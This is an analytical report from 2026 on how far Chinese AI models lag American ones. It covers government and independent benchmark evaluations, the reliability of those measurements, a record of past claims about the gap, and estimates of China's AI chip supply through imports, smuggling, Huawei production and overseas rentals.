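GLM-5.2 also did better on security than DeepSeek's models had in 2025, although anyone running its weights can remove the safeguards. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on it, and none succeeded. Attacks tailored by CAISI's software succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against the American models, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than those models did. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards. The 2025 security figures are therefore a poor guide to Chinese models in general, although people still cite them as one.

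In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AISI tested the cyber capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results a week after the model's release, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the test's most serious level on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 reached it on none.

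The testers also used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Two American models would probably complete it more often, since the most capable models tested earlier succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. The simulated network has no active defenders, so completing the attack doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

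UK AISI and CAISI warned that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability was unusually uncertain because it was based only on ExploitBench. Small differences between reports also deserve caution. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench in the joint assessment but 21 percent in CAISI's own report, presumably because the testers ran it differently.

### How far to trust the results

Outsiders can't check PortBench because its questions are private, and when CAISI published its V4 results, it had not yet released the detailed description of the test that it had promised. But the case for a substantial lag doesn't depend on PortBench. V4 also scored 33 points below GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, which was created by the ARC Prize Foundation rather than CAISI, and that gap is about the same as on PortBench. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, so other laboratories can run it. That would be useful because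 CAISI tested V4 on only some of the tasks and estimated the rest of its score.

The weighting is more debatable. CAISI weighted five subjects equally in the V4 evaluation, so the one abstract reasoning test counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined. V4 was 33 points behind GPT-5.5 in abstract reasoning but never more than three points behind in mathematics, a difference that a single score hides. Different weights would therefore have given a different lag.

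CAISI replies that it committed to the whole set of benchmarks in advance rather than selecting them by their results. That rules out the worst kind of cherry-picking but doesn't make the selection neutral, since CAISI already knew from its 2025 tests that DeepSeek was weakest in software engineering and cybersecurity. Those are sensible subjects for a government tester to emphasize, but a school choosing a mathematics tutor would want different ones.

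CAISI also tried to run the Chinese models fairly. It used the developers' recommended settings, and for GLM-5.2 it used Z.ai's own prompt on the mathematics tests. Without that prompt, the scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's reported results on two benchmarks. For tests that require a model to take actions, it gave every model the same basic software and limit on how much text it could process. This keeps the comparison even, though it may disadvantage a model designed to work with other tools.

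The cost comparisons are less convincing. In September 2025, CAISI reported that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance, and its announcement said DeepSeek lagged in cost. In May 2026, it compared V4 only with GPT-5.4 mini, the one American model that was neither much worse on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

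A comparison with one model can't show whether Chinese models are cheaper in general, and the result also depends on the task. V4 cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input, but about 20% less for output and about 80% less for input it had recently processed. V4 would therefore tend to be cheaper for an agent that rereads the same long file many times, while GPT-5.4 mini could be cheaper for short answers about long new documents. CAISI also counted only the tasks that both models solved, which leaves out hard tasks that only one could do.

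Finally, CAISI has a stake in the results of its tests. NIST describes it as a key part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and Lutnick used its first results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. That mission gives CAISI a reason to find American models ahead, and perhaps one to find Chinese models close behind, since that would make its work seem more urgent.

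The published results suggest that CAISI doesn't report only what its superiors want to hear. It found V4 cheaper than its American rival on most of the tests it compared, and it called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. British testers independently found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on their shorter cyber tasks, as CAISI had done. Any bias seems to be mostly in announcements such as Lutnick's statement, and the scores themselves are reasonably informative.

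### The reported halt to publication

On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction was to pause public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave it. The sources expected CAISI to keep testing models internally. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the news had intensified a debate in Washington over who should assess advanced AI.

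President Trump had signed the executive order a week earlier. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Gizmodo reported that some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

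Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on June 26, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd argued that the center had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and shown the public how those models compared with American ones. That is a strong argument for publishing scores, since companies can learn a great deal about a model from them with very little risk of helping hackers.

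If there was a pause, it was short. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and published it no earlier than July 17, the date of a stock market figure it includes. The Kimi K3 assessment followed on July 23 and the GLM-5.3 assessment on September 17. CAISI published these three assessments of Chinese models in about two months, while its first three came out over seven months. The administration may have lifted the pause or exempted Chinese models from it.

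The assessments became narrower. Those of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 dealt with cyber ability, so neither updated the estimate of the overall lag. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship. He noted that the AI Action Plan had specifically directed CAISI to study them. The plan calls for publishing such evaluations "as appropriate", which gives officials considerable discretion. CAISI's V4 evaluation had no censorship results either, so the change seems to have begun before the June order.

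Khanna also criticized the turnover in CAISI's leadership. Collin Burns lost the director's job in April after four days, and the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI then ranked it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee cited that ranking in November. The ranking doesn't show how far GLM-5.3 is behind the leading American models, because those models are closed.

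The committees' comparison with Mythos Preview came from Anthropic, which makes that model and competes with Z.ai. Anthropic's paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3's abilities were similarly strong to Mythos Preview's. In CAISI's July assessment, Mythos Preview had scored 57 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 had scored 21 percent. If Anthropic is right, Z.ai closed much of that gap with a model it announced two months after GLM-5.2.

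## Independent measures of the gap and the record of past claims

Researchers outside the US government have also measured the gap, and their results look even harder to reconcile. In the first half of 2026, Stanford reported that the gap had "effectively closed", while Epoch AI reported that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. Much of the disagreement arises because they used different units and tests.

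### What 2.7 percent means

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, took its figure for the gap from the Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In March 2026, the top-rated American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503, and the top-rated Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7 percent of the lower rating.

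That percentage means very little because the scale has an arbitrary zero. The Arena could subtract 1,000 from every rating without changing any of its predictions, and the same 39 points would become 8.4 percent. Only the difference between two ratings matters, because it predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other:

expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

By this formula, a 39-point lead means Opus 4.6 should win about 56 of every 100 comparisons with Dola-Seed. That is a small lead, but even large differences in ability produce modest win rates. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best open-weight model, the much weaker Vicuna-13B, by 174 points, which gives an expected win rate of only 73 percent.

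The American lead had also grown since DeepSeek's breakthrough. In February 2025, R1 was only five points behind OpenAI's o1, so voters would be expected to prefer R1 about 49 percent of the time. The gap had "effectively closed" compared with 2023, but it was wider by March 2026.

A small lead on the Arena is compatible with the eight-month lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, because Arena users often ask questions that both models can answer. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 percent of the time, by CAISI's results. If voters chose whichever model succeeded, and chose at random when both succeeded or both failed, GPT-5.5 would win 72 percent of the votes on that task.

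On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 99 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 almost never fails, but it wins barely more than half the votes because voters usually see two correct answers. If a quarter of the questions were like the first task and the rest like this one, GPT-5.5 would win about 56 percent of the votes, the same share as in Stanford's comparison. This mix is only an illustration, and real voters also care about style, but it shows how a large difference in ability can produce only a small lead in votes.

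Stanford HAI also questions the Arena's reliability. It cites research arguing that developers can privately test different versions of a model, and that training on Arena-style conversations can raise a model's rating without much improving its general performance. Developers in both countries could do this, so it is unclear which side benefits.

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, also gives the gap as a percentage. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, then fell to 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that Bloomberg put it at about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. China Daily is state-run, but it was repeating an American company's figure.

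A percentage gap between ordinary test scores is more meaningful than one between ratings, because a test score of zero means that the model got nothing right. But the percentage gap shrinks as both models approach 100. If the American model improves from 88 to 97 and the Chinese one from 80 to 94, the gap falls from 9 percent to 3 percent, even though the Chinese model goes from failing 1.7 times as often as the American one to failing twice as often.

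### Estimates in months

Epoch AI tries to avoid these problems with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks using a version of the method CAISI uses. Epoch AI's version also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months. It later compared open-weight and closed models and found that the best open ones had been an average of four months and eight points behind since January 2026. This comparison is a reasonable guide to China's position because the highest-scoring open models were Chinese.

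A gap of four months doesn't quite match a gap of eight points. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate eight points would take almost seven months. The comparison is difficult partly because the frontier moves in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, which falls between GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 and the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored that November. American developers therefore passed K2.6's level between five and eight months before its release, but nobody can say exactly when. The scores are also uncertain, and K2.6's could be anywhere from 148 to 159, although some of the same error would affect the American models.

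Britain's AI Security Institute measured only hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks and seven months behind in a simulated attack on a company network. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but it did worse in the network attack than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been one of the best American models at hacking.

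The institute thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its setup to get the most out of them. It also warns against applying the results to other abilities, or assuming that open models will soon repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

In the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against using one set of tests for the whole history of language models, because developers work on a popular benchmark until every good model scores highly and it no longer tells them apart. They divide the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use each era's own benchmarks. In each era, a leading lab moves ahead with a new approach and others work out how to copy it. Open models have taken about half as long to catch up each time.

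Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. Their results are good evidence that imitation is getting faster, but not that the gap will close, because the leading labs had usually released something better by the time open models caught up.

### How good was Kimi K3?

The most dramatic claims about China's progress in 2026 followed the announcement of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on July 16. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was by far the largest open-weight model yet. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), published the same day, warned that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations could overstate the model's reliability. But the next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's "commanding lead" was gone.

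Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, scored K3 at 57 on its index of nine tests. That put it level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the other results also compared K3 with Fable 5, including those in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) on AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office tasks.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | Source |
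|---|---|---|---|
| Building web pages (Arena rating) | 1,679 | 1,631 | The Decoder |
| AA-Briefcase (rating) | 1,543 | 1,574 | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval-AA, professional tasks (rating) | 1,668 | 1,760 | Artificial Analysis |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | 39% | Best US models close to 90% | The Decoder |

If all three ratings use the usual scale, K3 would beat Fable 5 in 57 percent of comparisons on web pages, 46 percent on AA-Briefcase and 37 percent on GDPval-AA. K3's lead on web pages was therefore slightly larger than the overall American lead on the Arena that March.

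K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, whose tasks are private, so Moonshot couldn't have seen them. This result is especially useful because V4 Pro's poor results on private tests had raised the suspicion that good Chinese scores came from familiar questions. K3 took almost an hour per task, however, and cost more to run than Opus 4.8, whereas on the Artificial Analysis index it had cost about half as much.

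The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, got very different estimates of K3's lag from two indexes. K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI had not yet published a score for K3, so scaling01 calculated one from the available results. That score, 155.5, corresponds to a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

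The two indexes test different things. Short programming problems and agent tasks make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was very good at those. The unofficial Epoch score included FrontierMath, where K3 did badly. For a company that wants an AI to build websites, six weeks may be the better estimate. Five months is a more convincing estimate of the gap in general ability, because the Epoch method accounts for how hard the tests are.

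Moonshot's choice of benchmarks also made K3 look stronger than it was. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 noted, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks. None tested cybersecurity, and they included little serious mathematics.

Test results don't support Fortune's (2026) description of K3 as a "Mythos-level model", and they are mixed on its claim that K3 arrived months ahead of schedule. Mythos Preview caused alarm because of its hacking ability, and UK AISI and CAISI found K3 far below the best American models at hacking. Fortune called K3 early because analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi observed that K3's unofficial Epoch score lay exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. K3 did beat the Chinese trend on the Artificial Analysis index, so it was a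 surprise, but only in certain kinds of work.

By autumn, American labs had moved further ahead on Epoch's scale. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. K3's unofficial score is about 10 points below Astra's, which is roughly nine months of progress at the usual rate. But K3 was no longer the newest Chinese model, and GLM-5.3 or V4.1 Flash may score higher. In November, the top two models on the index were still American, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

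The exact lag in December 2026 is therefore uncertain, but four to eight months fits most of the year's better measurements of general ability. It also fits a September Mozilla report that put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*.

### What public comparisons miss

Outsiders can only test models that developers let them use. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but its employees had been using a version since February 24, and the company did not make the model generally available. Based on Anthropic's own results, scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch's scale. K3 still scored well below that in July.

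Strong American models like Mythos Preview hardly affect the usual measure of the lag, which is how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Another measure is how long China will take to match today's best American model. Based on existing trends, scaling01 forecast that a Chinese model would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a plausible range of about 9 to 14 months. So China could be five months behind by the first measure and 11 by the second.

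Government policy can also change the measured gap. Fortune reported that the US government temporarily put export controls on Mythos and Fable, and initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. When American labs have to hold back their best models, the public gap shrinks even if Chinese models haven't improved. Chinese labs also have unreleased models, and outsiders know even less about those. But scaling01 suspects that American labs spend longer on safety testing, perhaps a month longer, which would make comparisons by release date understate their lead.

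Other omissions favor American models. Measures of ability don't account for price. AISI estimated that one long run of its network attack test cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so about 70 runs with V4 Pro would cost as much as one with Opus. Repeated runs could make up for a low success rate, but not for a step that V4 Pro can never complete. Tests in English may also underrate Chinese models. Yu Xiaohui, the former president of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks, though he thought they were weaker at demanding reasoning.

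Comparing only the best model from each country also leaves out how many companies can make a good one. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that three companies dominate the American frontier, while dozens of Chinese companies, including the food-delivery company Meituan, produce competitive models. That makes China's position less dependent on any one company and surprises like DeepSeek more likely, but it doesn't reduce the lag of the best Chinese model.

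### How earlier claims held up

Officials, executives and experts made claims about the gap long before most of these measurements existed. In October 2021, Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the Air Force's chief software officer, told the Financial Times that the United States had already lost to China in AI. In May 2024, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, estimated that the United States was two or three years ahead. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, put China three to six months behind in June 2025. That November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said China was going to win the AI race, then said in a statement that it was "nanoseconds" behind.

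Before releasing its first reasoning model in September 2024, OpenAI privately told officials, including some on the National Security Council, that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Katrina Mulligan, who handles the company's relations with military and intelligence officials, described this estimate at a conference in June 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025).

Early in 2026, Tang Jie, a cofounder of Zhipu, said the gap might be widening, according to Remler. In July, after K3 appeared, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In October, China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who said China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek and two to three months behind since.

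| Date | Speaker | Possible interest | Claim | Nearest measurement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 2021 | Chaillan | Had quit over the Pentagon's slowness | The US has already lost | Every frontier model since 2023 is American | Wrong so far |
| May 2024 | Schmidt | Invests in AI; chaired the 2021 AI commission | US lead of two or three years | Lag of at most 14 months since 2023 | Overstated the US lead |
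| By Sept. 2024 | OpenAI | Wants government business | OpenAI is four to six months ahead | R1 followed in about four months | About right |
| June 2025 | Sacks | Wanted lighter regulation and more exports | China is three to six months behind | Updated R1 was slightly over five months behind | About right |
| Nov. 2025 | Huang | Wants to sell chips to China | China will win; it is "nanoseconds" behind | Kimi K2 Thinking was about seven months behind | Forecast still open; closeness overstated |
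| Early 2026 | Tang | His company needs chips and capital | The gap may be widening | Arena gap grew from 5 to 39 points in a year | Plausible when he said it |
| June 2026 | Remler | Wants more government testing | Chinese models lag; the cyber gap is widening | AISI found a shrinking cyber lag in July | Right about the lag; widening doubtful |
| July 2026 | Fedasiuk | Works on US-China AI policy | China has caught up | K3 was six weeks to five months behind | Overstated |
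| Oct. 2026 | Zhang | Leads a Chinese AI institute | Two to three years before DeepSeek, two to three months since | Lag of 4 to 14 months since 2023 | Overstated the change |

The measurements for Sacks and Huang come from matching Chinese models with American models that had similar Epoch scores. DeepSeek's updated R1, from May 2025, scored almost the same as OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, scored between two American models released in March and April 2025.

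Some of the verdicts need qualifying. Epoch's index doesn't cover 2021, so Chaillan's claim can be compared only with what happened later. Part of his claim was also about the following 15 to 20 years, which nobody can judge yet. OpenAI's estimate is known only from Mulligan, who described it after DeepSeek had made it look accurate. By Mulligan's account, OpenAI was right about how long its lead would last but hadn't expected a Chinese lab to be the first to catch up.

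The gap in cyber ability can widen by one measure while it narrows by another. Remler found the distance between the best American and Chinese Cybench scores growing, while AISI measured the lag in months and found it shrinking. Both can be true if American models improve quickly enough, because their lead in points can grow even as Chinese models take less time to reach any given level. Remler also had no Cybench scores for newer Chinese models such as GLM-5 and V4. The same report forecast that Chinese models could meaningfully speed up hackers' work sometime in 2026, and GLM-5.3 appears to have reached that point by September.

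### Do the errors follow the speakers' interests?

The errors don't consistently lean one way. Schmidt overestimated the American lead, and Chaillan, Huang and Fedasiuk overestimated China. Zhang did both, which made DeepSeek's effect look larger than it was. But nine claims are a small sample, and dramatic ones are more likely to be remembered and quoted.

Before DeepSeek's breakthrough, people often thought China was years behind. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that some experts in late 2022 put the American lead at three years or more. Afterward, impressive Chinese releases led people to say that China had caught up. Schmidt quickly revised his view, saying by December 2024 that China had closed most of the gap in six months. Chaillan is an exception, having declared the contest lost before ChatGPT existed.

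People seem to have relied too heavily on the latest model when judging the gap. The gap looks smallest on the day a Chinese model comes out and larger again after a new American release. K3 appeared only a week after GPT-5.6 Sol, but American labs had better models on the way.

The speakers' interests explain their claims less well than one might expect. Huang's claim suits Nvidia, which argues that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese rivals. But Nvidia could as easily have argued that China was so far behind that selling it chips would do no harm. Sacks was arguing against regulation, which gave him reason to make the race sound close, but his estimate was about right. OpenAI had good reason to exaggerate its lead to officials it hoped to work with, but apparently didn't. Schmidt had chaired a commission that warned of China overtaking the United States, yet he overestimated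 the American lead.

How a claim was worded was a better guide to its accuracy than the speaker's interests. The two best estimates gave a range in months, which others could later compare with test results. Claims that use words like "lost", "win" and "caught up" are much harder to check, because the speaker can later say they meant something else. Fedasiuk, whose report said China had caught up, was less certain when he spoke to Chow the same month: "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on."

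## How much computing power China can reach

Analysts estimate how many AI chips Chinese developers can use by adding up those bought legally, smuggled in, made in China and rented in other countries.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with export controls, counts as about 0.15 of an H100. The conversion is rough. The H20 has fast memory, so it may be better than an H100 at answering users' questions. Huawei's chips often fall short of their rated speed because their software is less mature.

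ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter article from April 2026, has the fullest public count.

| Route | Estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
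| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had produced worldwide. A second ChinaTalk writer worked backward from the computing needed to train and run China's models and got almost the same total. The agreement gives the estimate some support, but the margins of error are so wide that the two figures could match by chance.

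Legal imports are the easiest to count because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. H20s make up nearly half of the legal total. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them before Washington blocked the chip in April 2025.

### Smuggled chips

Allen told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of large-scale chip smuggling before October 2023. By mid-2024, journalists at The Information had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines.

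In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) made the first detailed estimate of AI chip smuggling to China. According to its *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Part of the evidence came from three Chinese online marketplaces, where CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers thought this data was probably unreliable.

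Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure, 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It added up the known cases of chips leaving legitimate suppliers, about 282,000 H100e, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells, which gave 700,000.

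Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the list. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that was sending them on to China, but the indictment says that only $510 million worth arrived. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centers reportedly hold tens of thousands fewer Nvidia chips than it imported. If the missing chips were found in Malaysia, the list would shrink by more than a third.

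The adjustment for undetected smuggling is even less certain. Epoch AI thinks investigators and journalists have found between 10 and 80 percent of all chip smuggling, and the low end implies a total eight times as large as the high end does. It based its median of 25 percent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody knows the rate for chip smuggling.

Trade records provide a partial check on the scale of chip smuggling into China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents. This gap makes it hard to believe that smuggling was trivial.

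Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. Quartz contrasted this with Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department, who told lawmakers that diversion was "a fact" and was almost certainly right.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei designs most of China's home-produced AI computing power, under the name Ascend. A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon disc, called a wafer, and cuts it into pieces called dies. Some dies have flaws and don't work. The share that do is the yield, and an estimate of annual production is then:

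chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, uses two dies of about 665 square millimeters each. A standard wafer is 300 millimeters across and has room for about 80 of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of them. Suppose Huawei gets only 5,000 and the yield is 10 percent:

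5,000 × 12 × 80 × 0.10 ÷ 2 = 240,000 chips a year

Outsiders know neither the yield nor Huawei's share of the wafers, and changing them makes an enormous difference.

| Yield | Working dies per wafer | 910Cs a year from 5,000 wafers a month | 910Cs a year from 20,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 240,000 | 960,000 |
| 20% | 16 | 480,000 | 1,920,000 |
| 40% | 32 | 960,000 | 3,840,000 |
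| 60% | 48 | 1,440,000 | 5,760,000 |

Analysts can therefore estimate the same factory's output at anywhere from a quarter of a million chips to several million, and estimates at both extremes appeared in Washington in 2025.

Yield also depends on the size of the die, because a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw. If 30 percent of 665-square-millimeter dies work, a simple model of randomly scattered flaws implies that about 48 percent of 400-square-millimeter dies would work. A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, about 143, so it would produce about 69 working dies instead of 24. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei used dies of about 400 square millimeters in its newer chip, the Ascend 950.

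By 2026, however, Huawei's main problem was memory. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before new US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, about half of them with a slower kind of memory and only about 240,000 with Chinese-made HBM. With so little memory, a better yield would mostly give Huawei more processors that it couldn't finish.

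The 1.5 million chips would provide 880,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese HBM, its share could stay around 1 percent until 2028. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, cited a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which put Huawei at 1 to 2 percent of all US production in 2026.

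### Renting chips abroad

Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. A Chinese company that rents chips in Japan or Malaysia can use them without importing them, and until November 2026 this was generally legal. *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the data center contractor Introl, describes a deal worth more than $1.2 billion that gave the Chinese company Tencent the use of 15,000 Nvidia B200s near Osaka. Each B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the contract provided about 37,500 H100e.

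ChinaTalk added up known projects like this, the most important being a ByteDance cluster in Johor, Malaysia, then multiplied the total to account for undiscovered ones. The four major American cloud companies would not say how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

The article questioned whether Chinese companies could use distant chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data back and forth. A reader objected that this delay shouldn't prevent training. The reader was probably right, because the heavy traffic in training is between chips in the same building, and the engineers' distance from them matters little.

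### China's total against America's

According to *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk's figures for chips physically in China add up to 1.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or 9 percent of the world total. The two estimates share some data, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right. A ChinaTalk reader cited a Chinese government speech giving the country's AI compute as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That would be about 1.6 million H100e if officials were counting 16-bit arithmetic, and half that if they were counting 8-bit.

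The US therefore has about seven times as much compute as China. The spending estimates for 2025 give a similar ratio, with American cloud companies spending between 3.6 and 9 times as much as Chinese ones, depending on which Chinese figure is right.

China's share could be somewhat higher than these estimates. The Federal Reserve (2026) warned that Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing clusters covers only verified systems and should be treated as a lower bound. But missing clusters are unlikely to account for a sevenfold difference, and the gap between the largest sites is wider still. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e, or 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

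The gap is also growing. Nvidia is expected to produce more AI compute in 2026 alone than the leading designers had produced in total by the time of ChinaTalk's count. Chinese companies might struggle to keep up even if they could buy whatever they wanted, since the six leading Chinese AI firms earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### Two official views of Huawei

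In June 2025, Kessler told a congressional hearing that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Investing.com's *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that he was responding to lawmakers' fears that China was gaining ground. His figure suggested that the export controls were working, though he also warned that China was "catching up quickly".

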